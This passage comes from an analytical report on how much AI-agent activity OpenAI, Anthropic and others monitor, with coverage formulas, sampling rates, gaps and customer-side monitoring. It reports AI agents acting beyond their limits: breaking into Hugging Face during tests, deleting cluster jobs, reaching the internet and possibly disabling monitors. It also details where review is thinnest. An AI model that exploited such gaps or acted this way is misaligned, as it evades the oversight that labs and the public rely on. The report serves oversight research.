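risk-weighted coverage = r₁c₁ + r₂c₂ + … + rₙcₙ

Each r is a workload's share of the total risk, and each c is the share of that workload's activity that the monitor reviews, ideally counting only dangerous activity.

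Suppose a lab fully monitors ordinary coding, which makes up 98% of its traffic, but doesn't monitor security testing, which makes up the other 2%. Suppose also that each workload carries half the risk. Coverage by traffic is 98%, but coverage by risk is 50% (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0). In this example, an average piece of security testing is 49 times as risky as an average piece of coding, which could be realistic when the tests reward agents for breaking into computers.

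A lab can use the same weights to decide how to spend a limited review budget. If it can afford to review only 2% of its traffic, a uniform sample covers 2% of the risk. If it spends the whole budget on the security tests, it still covers 2% of the traffic but 50% of the risk. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes labs that take a milder version of this approach by sampling their highest-risk categories more heavily. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) want outside assessors to ask whether monitors adequately cover "consequential agent activity", which is a question about risk more than volume.

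Nobody can measure the weights directly. Serious incidents are rare, so a lab has few cases from which to estimate their probability, and the worst outcomes have never happened. Reasonable people at the same company could probably disagree about whether the security tests in the example carry 20% or 90% of the risk, which would make risk-weighted coverage 80% or 10%.

The available evidence is also skewed, because a lab learns about misbehaviour mostly where it has monitors. A workload without one will have a clean record and may get a low weight for that reason. Anthropic's experience suggests that a rarely sampled workload can still be risky. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents behind the company's higher misalignment risk rating all happened in a category that it sampled at 0.2%.

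The activity that a monitor doesn't cover may often be riskier than average. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* notes that where a monitor covers almost all internal coding, the gaps are mainly in custom or local setups. An employee who builds a special setup may well have done so because the standard one was too restrictive. Agents might also influence which activity goes unreviewed. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) examined both what fraction of agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could in principle disable the monitoring. If an agent can disable it, 99% coverage on ordinary days is little evidence that the monitoring will work when the agent has something to hide.

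A lab can use risk weights sensibly if it publishes them and shows how the coverage figure changes across a plausible range of weights. A single risk-weighted percentage with undisclosed weights would be worse than a plain count of transcripts, because outsiders could at least check the count.

### What a random sample can catch

Labs often review only a random sample of a workload. Let s be the sampling rate and k the number of bad transcripts. Each bad transcript has a chance of 1 − s of escaping review, so if the software makes a separate random choice for each one, all k escape with probability (1 − s)^k. The chance of reviewing at least one is therefore:

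1 − (1 − s)^k

At a sampling rate of 0.2%, 100 bad transcripts give only about an 18% chance that the monitor reads any of them. It takes about 1,500 bad transcripts to reach 95%. The table gives the chance for other combinations.

| Bad transcripts | Sampling rate 0.2% | Sampling rate 5% | Sampling rate 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 5% | 25% |
| 10 | 2% | 40% | 94% |
| 100 | 18% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
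| 1,500 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is good at measuring common behaviour. Suppose a lab reviews 2,000 of its million transcripts, or 0.2%. If agents slightly exceed their instructions in 5% of all transcripts, and the monitor recognises this, the lab will find about 100 cases and can estimate the true rate as between 4% and 6%. The precision depends mainly on the number of transcripts it reviews, not on the percentage, so a tiny share of a very large workload can be enough.

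The chance of catching a single rare, serious act depends on the percentage of transcripts sampled. A 0.2% sample will miss a single disastrous transcript 499 times out of 500, even if the sample includes thousands of harmless ones.

A monitor can also read a bad transcript without flagging it. If d is the detection rate, the chance of flagging at least one bad transcript becomes 1 − (1 − sd)^k. With a detection rate of 80%, the 18% above falls to about 15%. Detection also matters for the common argument that a model that misbehaves repeatedly will be caught. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, paraphrases Anthropic as arguing that a model would have to think about a serious plan so much that the company would catch it at least once. thezvi doubts that such thoughts would look distinct from the lesser misbehaviour that labs already see and tolerate. If they don't look distinct,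 d is close to zero and even a very large k may not help.

The formulas also assume that transcripts are independent, but agents' transcripts are often related. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another shared a message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. If a lab had sampled transcripts individually at a rate of 0.2%, it would have had about a 75% chance of reading at least one of those 700. If it had instead sampled whole test runs at the same rate, and all 700 agents belonged to one run, the chance would have been 0.2%, because the monitor would have read either all of their transcripts or none.

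Correlation also affects detection, because if agents share a method, the monitor may miss them all for the same reason. Suppose the monitor has an 80% chance of recognising the method, and if it does, it flags every instance it reads. The chance of catching the attack then can't exceed 80%, however many transcripts the monitor reads. If it instead had an independent 80% chance of flagging each bad transcript it read, 5,000 bad transcripts at a 0.2% sampling rate would bring the chance of catching the attack above 99.9%.

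A reviewer may also have to read two transcripts together to spot a plan, for example when one agent prepares a file and another runs it. If a lab samples 0.2% of transcripts independently, the chance that it picks both is about four in a million. Sampling related transcripts as a group works better for this kind of misbehaviour, even though the lab then looks at fewer separate groups.

### Subagents, missing prompts and late reviews

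A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its job. Suppose a parent agent takes 100 steps and starts five subagents that take 200 steps each, and the monitor reads only the parent's transcript. Coverage is 100% if the lab counts jobs, about 17% if it counts transcripts, and about 9% if it counts steps. The parent's transcript may contain only the instructions it gave the subagents and the summaries they returned. The safest method is to count each subagent separately, and to count it as covered only if the monitor reviews that subagent's transcript.

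In an incident at Anthropic, a subagent deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster. Neither the subagent nor its parent was monitored. According to rud.is, the company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this because no monitoring record exists. A monitor on the parent alone might have caught the decision to delegate the work, but it would probably not have shown why the subagent deleted what it did.

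A completion-only monitor is another awkward case. It can catch openly stated deception but often can't recognise overreach, because it doesn't see the prompts. The lab could treat this monitor's transcripts as covered and use a lower detection rate for overreach, or treat them as covered for deception but not for overreach. Either works in the chain formula as long as the lab accounts for the missing prompts exactly once. The serious error would be to combine this monitor's coverage with a detection rate from tests in which the monitor saw everything.

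Timing also makes coverage ambiguous. In August 2026, Anthropic found an incident from January that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its first search for such incidents had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which staff found while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, first scanning them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. The review was huge by number of transcripts, but the first scan would not have picked out an agent that stayed offline and lied about its results.

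A coverage figure needs a deadline as well as a denominator, because transcripts can be covered late, as the January ones were: they were not yet covered in February but were by the end of August. A lab might review 60% of its transcripts within an hour and 99% within a month. The right figure for the chain formula depends on the harm. A month is far too late to stop a break-in at another company, but it may be soon enough to remove a weakness an agent has planted in unreleased code.

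## How much internal agent activity the labs monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. In July, METR estimated that as little as 75% of another type of internal agent traffic at OpenAI was eligible for monitoring. That summer, Anthropic's monitors read anywhere from one in 5,000 items to all of them, depending on the type of traffic. These figures differ mainly because they measure different things.

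### OpenAI's 99.9% and METR's lower estimates

OpenAI's March figure covered the coding agents its employees use. The unmonitored traffic, less than 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local setups, and the company said it was working to close that gap. Closing it may take more work than its size suggests, because OpenAI may have to connect each custom setup to the logging system separately.

The 99.9% figure was OpenAI's own and counted only coding activity. If coding had made up 60% of what its agents did in-house, OpenAI could have reported the same figure while monitoring only about 60% of their total activity. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic.

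The July estimates came from Rein of METR and Kaufman of Redwood Research, two outsiders who worked inside OpenAI. They had access to the company's code and the configuration of its monitors, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They depended on the company for access, but they could examine how the system worked instead of relying on announcements about it.

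They estimated the share of traffic eligible for monitoring, which is an upper limit on coverage, at 99.2% for internal Codex use and roughly 75% to 94% for agents that use the Responses API. This API lets a program send a prompt to one of OpenAI's models and get back text or a request for a tool call, so an employee can write a script that runs an agent without using Codex. Cross reports that the 75% to 94% range applies only to models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, and that METR attached substantial uncertainty to it in both directions.

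Some press reports described this denominator too broadly. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* gives the same range for the company's internal agent traffic from these models in general. That wording seems to include Codex, so a reader could wrongly conclude that up to a quarter of employees' coding sessions were outside the monitor's coverage.

All three percentages can be correct. The 75% to 94% range covers different traffic from the other two figures, and before the summer OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest. If Codex and API traffic are separate and each made up half of the strong models' internal agent work, between 87% and 97% of the total would have been eligible. If the API's share were 80%, the range would be 80% to 95%. These shares are hypothetical, but they show that the Codex figure can be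 close to 100% even when there is a large gap overall.

The difference between 99.9% and 99.2% means that the share outside the system was at least eight times as large in July as in March. In a million sessions, fewer than 1,000 would have been outside the system at the March rate and about 8,000 at the July rate. Employees may have built more custom setups in those four months, or Rein and Kaufman may have found traffic that OpenAI had overlooked. The categories "coding traffic" and "Codex traffic" may also differ slightly, or one company may have counted tokens and the other sessions.

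### OpenAI's claims in October and November

By October, OpenAI had extended its monitoring beyond coding. It now monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations as well as internal Codex use, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Monitoring evaluations is a substantial improvement because the Hugging Face attack began in tests that had no active misbehaviour monitor. In OpenAI's replay of the attack, the first alert came more than 30 hours before the point where the agents had originally broken in.

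The word "all" refers to which workloads have a monitor, but the depth of review varies between them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* does not list evaluations among the workloads that skip the activation probes, so the reviewer, a language model, presumably reads only the evaluation transcripts that the probes flag and a random 5% of the rest. If the probes flagged 10% of evaluation transcripts, the reviewer would read 14.5% of the total, or about one in seven, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it monitored all its evaluations.

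The October list omits agents that employees run through the API, which had the lowest eligibility in July. In November, OpenAI made the broader claim that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools, which should include those agents. But a deployment can count as monitored even if some of its sessions are not reviewed. Codex was a monitored deployment in July, for example, although 0.8% of its traffic could not be monitored.

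| Date in 2026 | Activity counted | Share | Meaning of the share | Who made the claim or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Internal coding traffic | 99.9% | Monitored | OpenAI |
| 21 July | Internal Codex traffic | 99.2% | Eligible for monitoring | Rein and Kaufman |
| 21 July | Agents using the Responses API with models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | Roughly 75–94% | Eligible for monitoring | Rein and Kaufman |
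| October | Frontier reinforcement learning runs, evaluations and internal Codex use | "All" | Monitored, at varying depth | OpenAI, as reported by Business Today |
| November | Internal deployments that use tools | "All" | Monitored | OpenAI |

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have verified the October and November claims. Rein and Kaufman's estimates stop at 21 July, and Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) quotes METR's caveat that the exercise did not establish "the expanded system's current coverage". There is some evidence that the expansion is real, though it comes from OpenAI. In September, the monitors flagged a model that had reached the internet during a training run, so they must have covered at least that run, but this doesn't show how many other runs they covered.

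The public can't check the July estimates in detail either. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. The Straits Times reports that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Outsiders therefore have to trust how METR and Redwood estimated the range, though the two groups have less reason than OpenAI to make it look high.

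### Anthropic's rates by type of traffic

Anthropic's published accounts of its monitoring also began with coding agents. Its February risk report described offline monitoring of Claude Code use, and in an April report Anthropic said it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. Its August risk report gave separate rates for five types of internal traffic. According to thezvi, that report covers the period up to 15 July, so the rates predate most of the changes Anthropic made in response to the summer's incidents.

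The table shows rud.is's summary of the rates. A scaffold is the software around a model that carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Tool-use markers are signs in the traffic that the model was using tools.

| Type of internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended thinking from common agent scaffolds | Completions only | All |
| Output with extended thinking and tool-use markers | Completions only | 5% |
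| Tool calls with a potentially serious effect, from common coding scaffolds | Prompts and completions | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with tool-use markers | Prompts and completions | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompts and completions | 0.02%, applied inconsistently |

The 100% coverage in the first row applies only to output with extended thinking from widely used scaffolds, and the monitor doesn't receive the user's instructions. If an employee writes their own scaffold, this monitor's coverage falls to 5%, and the fuller monitor covers 0.2% of traffic instead of 25% of the most serious tool calls. An agent using the same model for the same work could therefore get far less review because an employee chose a different scaffold.

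At the lowest rates, a monitor has very little chance of noticing a single act of misbehaviour. The incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating all came from the activity in the 0.2% row. At 0.02%, misbehaviour would have to appear in about 3,500 items before the monitor had a 50% chance of reading even one. The last row may be mostly ordinary conversations without tools, where such a low rate would be less worrying.

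According to rud.is, roughly half of agent-scaffold tokens reach the fuller monitor, even though it selects tool calls at a rate of at most 25%. This is probably because the monitor also receives much of what came before each selected call, and sessions with more serious calls are more likely to have one selected. If Anthropic selects calls independently at 25%, the monitor has a 25% chance of reading any of a session with one serious call, but about a 94% chance with ten. The token figure may overstate how much text the monitor checks for misbehaviour, since it may use the earlier text only as background to the selected call.

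The five rates can't be combined into one coverage figure for the company, because some output may belong in both the first and third rows, and the calculation would need the volume of each type of traffic. The rates also apply only to traffic that reaches the monitoring system, so "all" in the first row leaves out an unknown amount of that type that the system never receives. According to rud.is, Anthropic admits that its coverage doesn't extend to all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. At the time of the report, offline monitoring still missed some employees and some use of computing clusters with sensitive resources.

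Anthropic also reported these rates itself. A METR employee spent three weeks testing its monitoring from the inside, but in February and March, months before the August report. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing numbers as unflattering as 0.02%, and a lab that wanted to mislead readers would be unlikely to choose them. But outsiders can't tell from the sampling rates how much activity the system never receives.

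### What Anthropic changed after the summer's incidents

The August table has no separate row for evaluations. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It did not give the sampling rate. It said its earlier security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations.

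Anthropic then built a classifier to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic resumed internal hacking tests with this classifier in place. It also deployed a similar classifier in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, though it kept some of those environments paused until staff could review them or an updated classifier was ready. These classifiers add real-time coverage for one kind of danger, but they would not target an agent that stayed inside its sandbox and lied about its results.

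In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". This should have closed some of the gaps in the August report, but "most" could mean 60% or 99%. The announcement also didn't say how much of the newly included traffic the monitors would read.

Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, but had not finished them as of 31 August. These controls might improve coverage more than a higher sampling rate would, because sampling can't reach an agent whose activity never enters the monitoring system.

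### Google, Meta and other developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers monitoring at four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

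METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Monitoring matters most for opportunity, which depends on whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

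This is the most relevant outside evidence on Google and Meta, and it is not very reassuring. METR could hardly have reached this conclusion if all four companies had monitored their agents thoroughly enough to rule out small rogue deployments. But the finding applies to the industry as a whole and does not assess Google's or Meta's monitoring in particular. METR also considered several factors besides monitoring, and it did not claim that any agent had started such a deployment.

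The conclusion is consistent with OpenAI's 99.9% figure from the same month. That figure describes coding traffic, and a small rogue deployment needs only one unmonitored place to start, which could be outside that traffic. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months as models grew more capable, so the same gaps in coverage would become more dangerous even if they did not widen.

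The report's executive summary gives no coverage percentage for any of the four companies. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and could have information about themselves redacted or anonymized. METR pointed out redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies had no right to approve the report itself, which gave METR more independence than in its earlier work with companies. But METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with them, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

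xAI and the Chinese developers are not among the four participants, so METR's conclusion doesn't cover their internal agents. Nor does the list of participants show which companies were willing to take part at first. METR let any participant leave without public notice before it had approved the release of its information, so a company could have begun the exercise and dropped out.

### What can be compared between labs

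It would be a mistake to set OpenAI's 99.2% beside Anthropic's 0.2% and conclude that OpenAI monitored about 500 times as much. The first figure is the share of one workload that was eligible for review, and the second is the sampling rate for a different workload. Coverage depends on both:

coverage = share of activity that is eligible × share of eligible activity that a monitor reads

Outsiders have an estimate of the first number for internal Codex traffic in July, and they have the second number for Anthropic's common agent scaffolds. They don't have both numbers for either lab, so the two labs' coverage can't be compared exactly.

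Coding agents allow the fairest rough comparison, because the labs' figures are only six days apart and both labs monitored these agents more closely than most other workloads. OpenAI's monitor read the full context of a session, including the instructions, and 99.2% of Codex traffic was eligible for it. Anthropic's fuller monitor also read the instructions, but it saw only about half of the tokens from agent scaffolds. If OpenAI's monitor read most of the eligible sessions, OpenAI probably had better coverage of coding agents for misbehaviour that a monitor can recognise only by comparing an action with the instructions. The difference may have been small for misbehaviour that an agent states in its reasoning, because Anthropic's completion-only monitor read all the extended thinking that it received from common scaffolds.

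The comparison is much weaker for other internal agents. Anthropic's fuller monitor read 0.2% of other API traffic with tool-use markers. At OpenAI, 75% to 94% of the comparable traffic was eligible for review, but the lab could have reviewed nearly all of it or only a small sample. Neither lab has published the rate at which it monitored evaluations before the incidents, although both have since said that they expanded their monitoring.

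METR's summary doesn't include enough information to place Google or Meta in this comparison. In March, a researcher who worked on OpenAI's monitor said that, as far as he knew, other labs' monitoring was worse in resources, coverage and capability. He may be right, but he works for one of the competitors and gave no figures. Labs that publish no rates may monitor less than Anthropic, which published low ones.

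More detailed figures would make comparison easier, but they could also help a model avoid review. If a model's training data revealed which traffic its developer sampled at 0.02%, the model could misbehave where it was least likely to be noticed. Anthropic published its rates but left its description of specific weaknesses out of the public report, partly to keep that description out of training data. This seems reasonable, since a percentage would help a model much less than instructions for switching the monitor off.

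## What labs can monitor when customers run the agents

When a lab employee's agent does something odd, the lab can look up the task, inspect the machines and ask the employee. A customer's agent also uses a model hosted by the lab or a cloud company, but the customer chooses the tools, and often the customer's own software carries out the commands. In those cases the lab sees only the text that enters and leaves the model, and it may have promised not to store that text. How much the lab can monitor depends mainly on how the customer accesses the model.

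### The lab's own apps and coding tools

Labs can see the most of what agents do when customers run them in the labs' own products. Codex is OpenAI's software, so OpenAI can tell which steps belong to one session and what the user asked for. OpenAI may see even more of what its "dots" do. These are the always-on agents described in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Each dot has its own computer and works in the apps its user connects, and OpenAI runs a separate check before the dot acts. If OpenAI hosts those computers, it could compare a dot's transcript with the computer's logs, which it can't easily do for an agent on a customer's laptop.

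OpenAI also stores many of these conversations. It lets customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare decide how long it keeps their data. Slack's app listing, *ChatGPT Agents*, gives a minimum retention period of 90 days for the ChatGPT agents that companies use inside Slack. OpenAI removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. But a safety team can't necessarily search the stored conversations. According to the same listing, OpenAI has built internal services to help keep business customers' data out of its own logging and data warehouses.

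### Joining API requests into one session

On the API, the customer's software runs the agent's loop. A job of 300 steps reaches the lab as 300 requests, mixed in with requests from the customer's other agents. A late request usually repeats the conversation so far, so a monitor that reads it may see most of the history. But the customer's software may shorten the earlier text, start a subagent or pass the work to a new conversation, and then the lab can't be sure which requests belong to the same job. It could look for requests that open with the same text, but only if it keeps some record of earlier requests.

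In its February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but not on its public API. This limits what a lab can measure as well as what it can stop. If a monitor flags 1,000 tool calls on the API, they could come from 1,000 agents that each overstepped once, or from one agent that did so 1,000 times. The lab can calculate the share of requests that looked wrong, but not the share of agents that misbehaved.

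An attack can also go unnoticed when it is split across separate requests, because each may look harmless by itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites Anthropic's September description of an operation against roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

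Some features of OpenAI's Responses API let OpenAI recognise a new request as the continuation of an old one. A customer's software can carry the model's reasoning over from one request to the next, keep one connection (a WebSocket) open for the whole conversation, or have OpenAI condense a conversation that has grown too long. The reasoning can carry over even if OpenAI stores nothing, because OpenAI can return it in encrypted form for the customer's software to send back with the next request.

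How long a lab keeps API traffic determines how far back it can look for related requests. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for its high-performance models, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、ゼロデータ保持を維持する新安全技術 30日保持のAnthropicと異なるアプローチ* (2026). Thirty days should be enough to reconstruct most jobs, but it would not have covered Anthropic's internal incident from January, which the company discovered in August.

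### Cloud resellers, no-retention contracts and open weights

Customers can also use Claude through a cloud company, which may run the monitor itself. In November 2026 Anthropic launched Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a monitoring system for business customers. Help Net Security reports that on Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs these safeguards and the data never leaves the provider's environment. Anthropic therefore depends on Amazon and Google to run the monitor properly. If an attacker split an operation between the two clouds, each provider would hold only part of the record. EFS doesn't yet support Microsoft's cloud service, Foundry.

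Labs can monitor even less when a customer has a zero-data-retention contract, because they keep neither the prompt nor the response after processing a request. OpenAI makes an exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026). A filter can still check each request during processing, but it can't compare that request with earlier ones.

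Both labs have tried to solve this by analysing related requests without keeping the content themselves. OpenAI announced its system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August, and the consultancy Convective dates the start of the rollout to 22 September in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, though OpenAI is also developing an option to store it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI a limited signal about the type of activity. OpenAI uses this signal to decide whether to restrict the customer. According to Mynavi News, the system is aimed at users who test OpenAI's safeguards over several conversations or combine accounts, and at agents that carry on after their user has told them to stop.

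EFS similarly moves conversations into storage that the customer controls. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that when the monitor finds something suspicious, it creates a file with the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reads those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, which receives only metadata. Anthropic calls the file a "Safety Case", but it is an alert record, unrelated to the structured arguments of the same name.

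This arrangement works well if the culprit is a rogue employee, a hijacked account or the agent itself, because the customer's security team wants to know and can find out what the agent had permission to do. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, because Anthropic has to rely on the customer's account of any transcript its monitor flags. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, which may keep out many such customers.

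Labs can't monitor agents that other people run on open-weight models. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Their requests don't reach the lab, so it can't log them or link sessions together. A company that hosts the model for others could monitor its own customers, but the lab can't make every host do so.

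### OpenAI's monitor for outside use of Astra

Most monitoring of customers' traffic has looked for misuse, which a filter can often recognise from a single exchange. Google DeepMind's research on activation probes, from around the start of 2026, covers requests for help with hacking, and its probes read only the input. Reading the input may be enough to recognise a dangerous request, but it can't show that an agent did something its user never asked for.

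OpenAI began monitoring outside customers' agents for misbehaviour when it released GPT-6 Astra. Before the release, it gave as its reason that a misaligned model with advanced hacking skills could do serious damage even without a malicious user, whether a customer or the lab was running it. OpenAI says it has added misalignment monitoring to "all tool-using inference" in its external deployment of Astra, and that this takes significant compute.

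Among other models, OpenAI applies the external monitor to tool use by those above its critical threshold for cyber capability, according to Diario TI. OpenAI had published system cards for GPT-6.2 by December, and under this rule any successor to Astra gets the monitor only if it crosses the threshold. The threshold reflects how much damage a model could do, not how often it misbehaves. In OpenAI's simulation, the older GPT-5.6 Sol drew about twice as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Astra, yet customers' Sol agents appear to fall outside the rule.

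OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a monitor that checks whether an agent is properly interpreting its user's instructions when the consequences could be serious, such as when transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. The monitor reviews the agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for the result. On some routes, the monitor can stop a conversation in progress.

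| Customer's route to Astra | Does the monitor review it? | Can the monitor stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Yes | Yes, and the user can sometimes let it continue |
| Responses API, with a feature that preserves the conversation | Yes | Yes, and the conversation can't resume |
| Responses API, without such a feature | Yes, according to the developer guide | No, but it can send an alert |
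| Chat Completions API | No | No |

The last two rows show why it matters whether OpenAI can link requests from the same agent. To stop an agent, OpenAI must recognise its next request and refuse it. Without a feature that preserves the conversation, OpenAI doesn't know which of a customer's later requests come from a particular agent, even if the monitor flags that agent for deleting the wrong files.

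OpenAI's documents conflict on the third row. According to the help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the system monitors Responses API requests when they use one of the features that preserve a conversation. The developer guide also includes requests without these features. The guide is probably right, since it is more detailed and fits Diario TI's account, but a customer whose agents don't use these features could reasonably think, after reading only the help page, that they were not monitored.

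The fourth row is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's claim about "all tool-using inference". Chat Completions is an older API that also lets developers give a model tools. OpenAI may not offer tools with Astra through it, or may have worded its claim imprecisely. Other safety checks still apply there, but a customer's agent running through Chat Completions would have no misbehaviour monitor from OpenAI. In November, OpenAI said more cautiously that it monitored frontier models across "most" internal and external deployment settings.

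The external system also escalates alerts differently. Inside OpenAI, a serious alert can reach the company's security staff, but Diario TI reports that OpenAI doesn't routinely pass customers' cases to its own human reviewers. OpenAI can pause the conversation and send business customers an alert. If an agent runs on a route where OpenAI can't stop it and the customer hasn't set up alerts, a correct flag may reach nobody. Escalation would then be zero in the chain calculation for stopping a harmful act, however good the monitor's coverage and detection were.

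Anthropic's monitoring of customers' agents for misbehaviour is newer still. Its misuse filters already check released models in real time, but EFS only opened as a public beta on 23 November. Help Net Security reports that EFS can help detect agents that act beyond their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. Anthropic describes this as one use of EFS, which also looks for deliberate misuse, so customers can't assume it detects both equally well.

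### The dispute over privacy

Business customers have good reasons to resist monitoring. An agent's transcript may contain source code, medical records or contracts that the agent opened while working and that nobody chose to send to the lab. Once a lab stores a copy, someone could steal it, or a court could order the lab to hand it over. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic's 30-day policy drew concern from David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council of science advisers, as well as Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Alex Karp of Palantir. Nadella and Karp have a commercial interest because their companies' customers have strict rules about data, but those customers' worries are still real.

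One argument for wider monitoring is that labs can't find some failures by themselves. OpenAI concedes that what it learns from its own researchers' agents may not apply elsewhere. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only across the full range of real use. Her method at OpenAI uses reasoning models to study how users respond, so as to detect and diagnose mistakes that nobody had anticipated. The method needs real conversations, and a customer whose conversations the lab never keeps can contribute few.

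A customer can accept more risk to its own systems in return for privacy, but it can't accept risk on behalf of another company that its agent might break into. This seems to me the strongest reason not to leave monitoring entirely up to the customer, at least for models that are good at hacking.

As a compromise, the labs let software read what their staff may not. Under EFS, no one at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers. This addresses much of the worry about employees prying, but it makes the monitor harder to improve. Anthropic learns that the monitor has flagged a harmless job only if the customer reports it, and may never learn that the monitor has missed a harmful one. OpenAI's system raises a similar difficulty. In August, The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that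 OpenAI had given little detail about how it would handle false positives, except that customers could investigate an alert themselves and choose to share information in an appeal.

Short retention protects customers from leaks of old data, but it also deletes evidence that a later investigation might need. Both labs have also tied their demands to risk. Anthropic introduced its retention period for high-performance models, and OpenAI reserves its external monitor for models with critical cyber capability. This seems a sensible place to start, because it leaves most customers' privacy alone and focuses on the models that could do the most harm to outsiders. Customers evidently want a solution, since Abdullahi reports that more than 100 of them, including a quarter of the Fortune 100, helped Anthropic develop EFS.

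### What the deploying company has to do

The company that deploys an agent knows things the lab doesn't, such as whether its finance department wanted certain records deleted. OpenAI's developer guide therefore treats a flag as a reason to look at what the agent did, not as proof that the agent or the user did anything wrong. It also tells developers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. Approval matters because the agent keeps working while the monitor reviews it, and may finish a transfer before the monitor finds a problem.

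When OpenAI stops a conversation, the customer's software receives an error. The software should then send no further actions for that conversation and not automatically retry the job. The customer has to keep the relevant records, tell the person responsible for the task, and check what the agent has already changed, because stopping the conversation doesn't reverse those changes. An alert that marks a request as paused means only that OpenAI has registered the block, so the customer must check separately that the agent has stopped.

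To receive alerts, a customer has to provide a server and configure each API project separately, so a company with 20 projects could easily leave one out. Alerts from ChatGPT, and from Codex accounts that sign in through ChatGPT, need a separate setup that only the workspace's owner can create. People with personal accounts can't use the workspace alerts and depend on what the product shows them when it pauses or stops.

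Under the broad definition in the NIST report by Rao and colleagues, just storing the alerts would count as monitoring. A safety claim depends more on whether someone reads them and has the authority to switch the agent off.

Customers with zero-retention contracts most need to keep their own logs of what their agents do. OpenAI's alerts never contain a transcript, and for these customers the alert may omit even the general reason for the flag. OpenAI also can't give them a detailed explanation or let them resume the conversation. Without its own logs, such a customer may learn that something looked wrong but have no way to find out what.

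## Gaps left on purpose: cost, sampling and unmonitored tests

Labs leave much customer traffic unreviewed because they have promised customers privacy. They have made no such promise about their own agents' work, yet they have left parts of it unreviewed too, sometimes by mistake and sometimes deliberately. They usually decide against review because it costs too much or because another safeguard seems to make it unnecessary. Relying on another safeguard instead of review led to the most serious incidents of 2026.

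### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimated on 18 August 2026 that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute that monitored agents use for inference, the computation a model performs to produce output. The estimate is for the multistage system OpenAI built over the summer, not the single reviewer from March.

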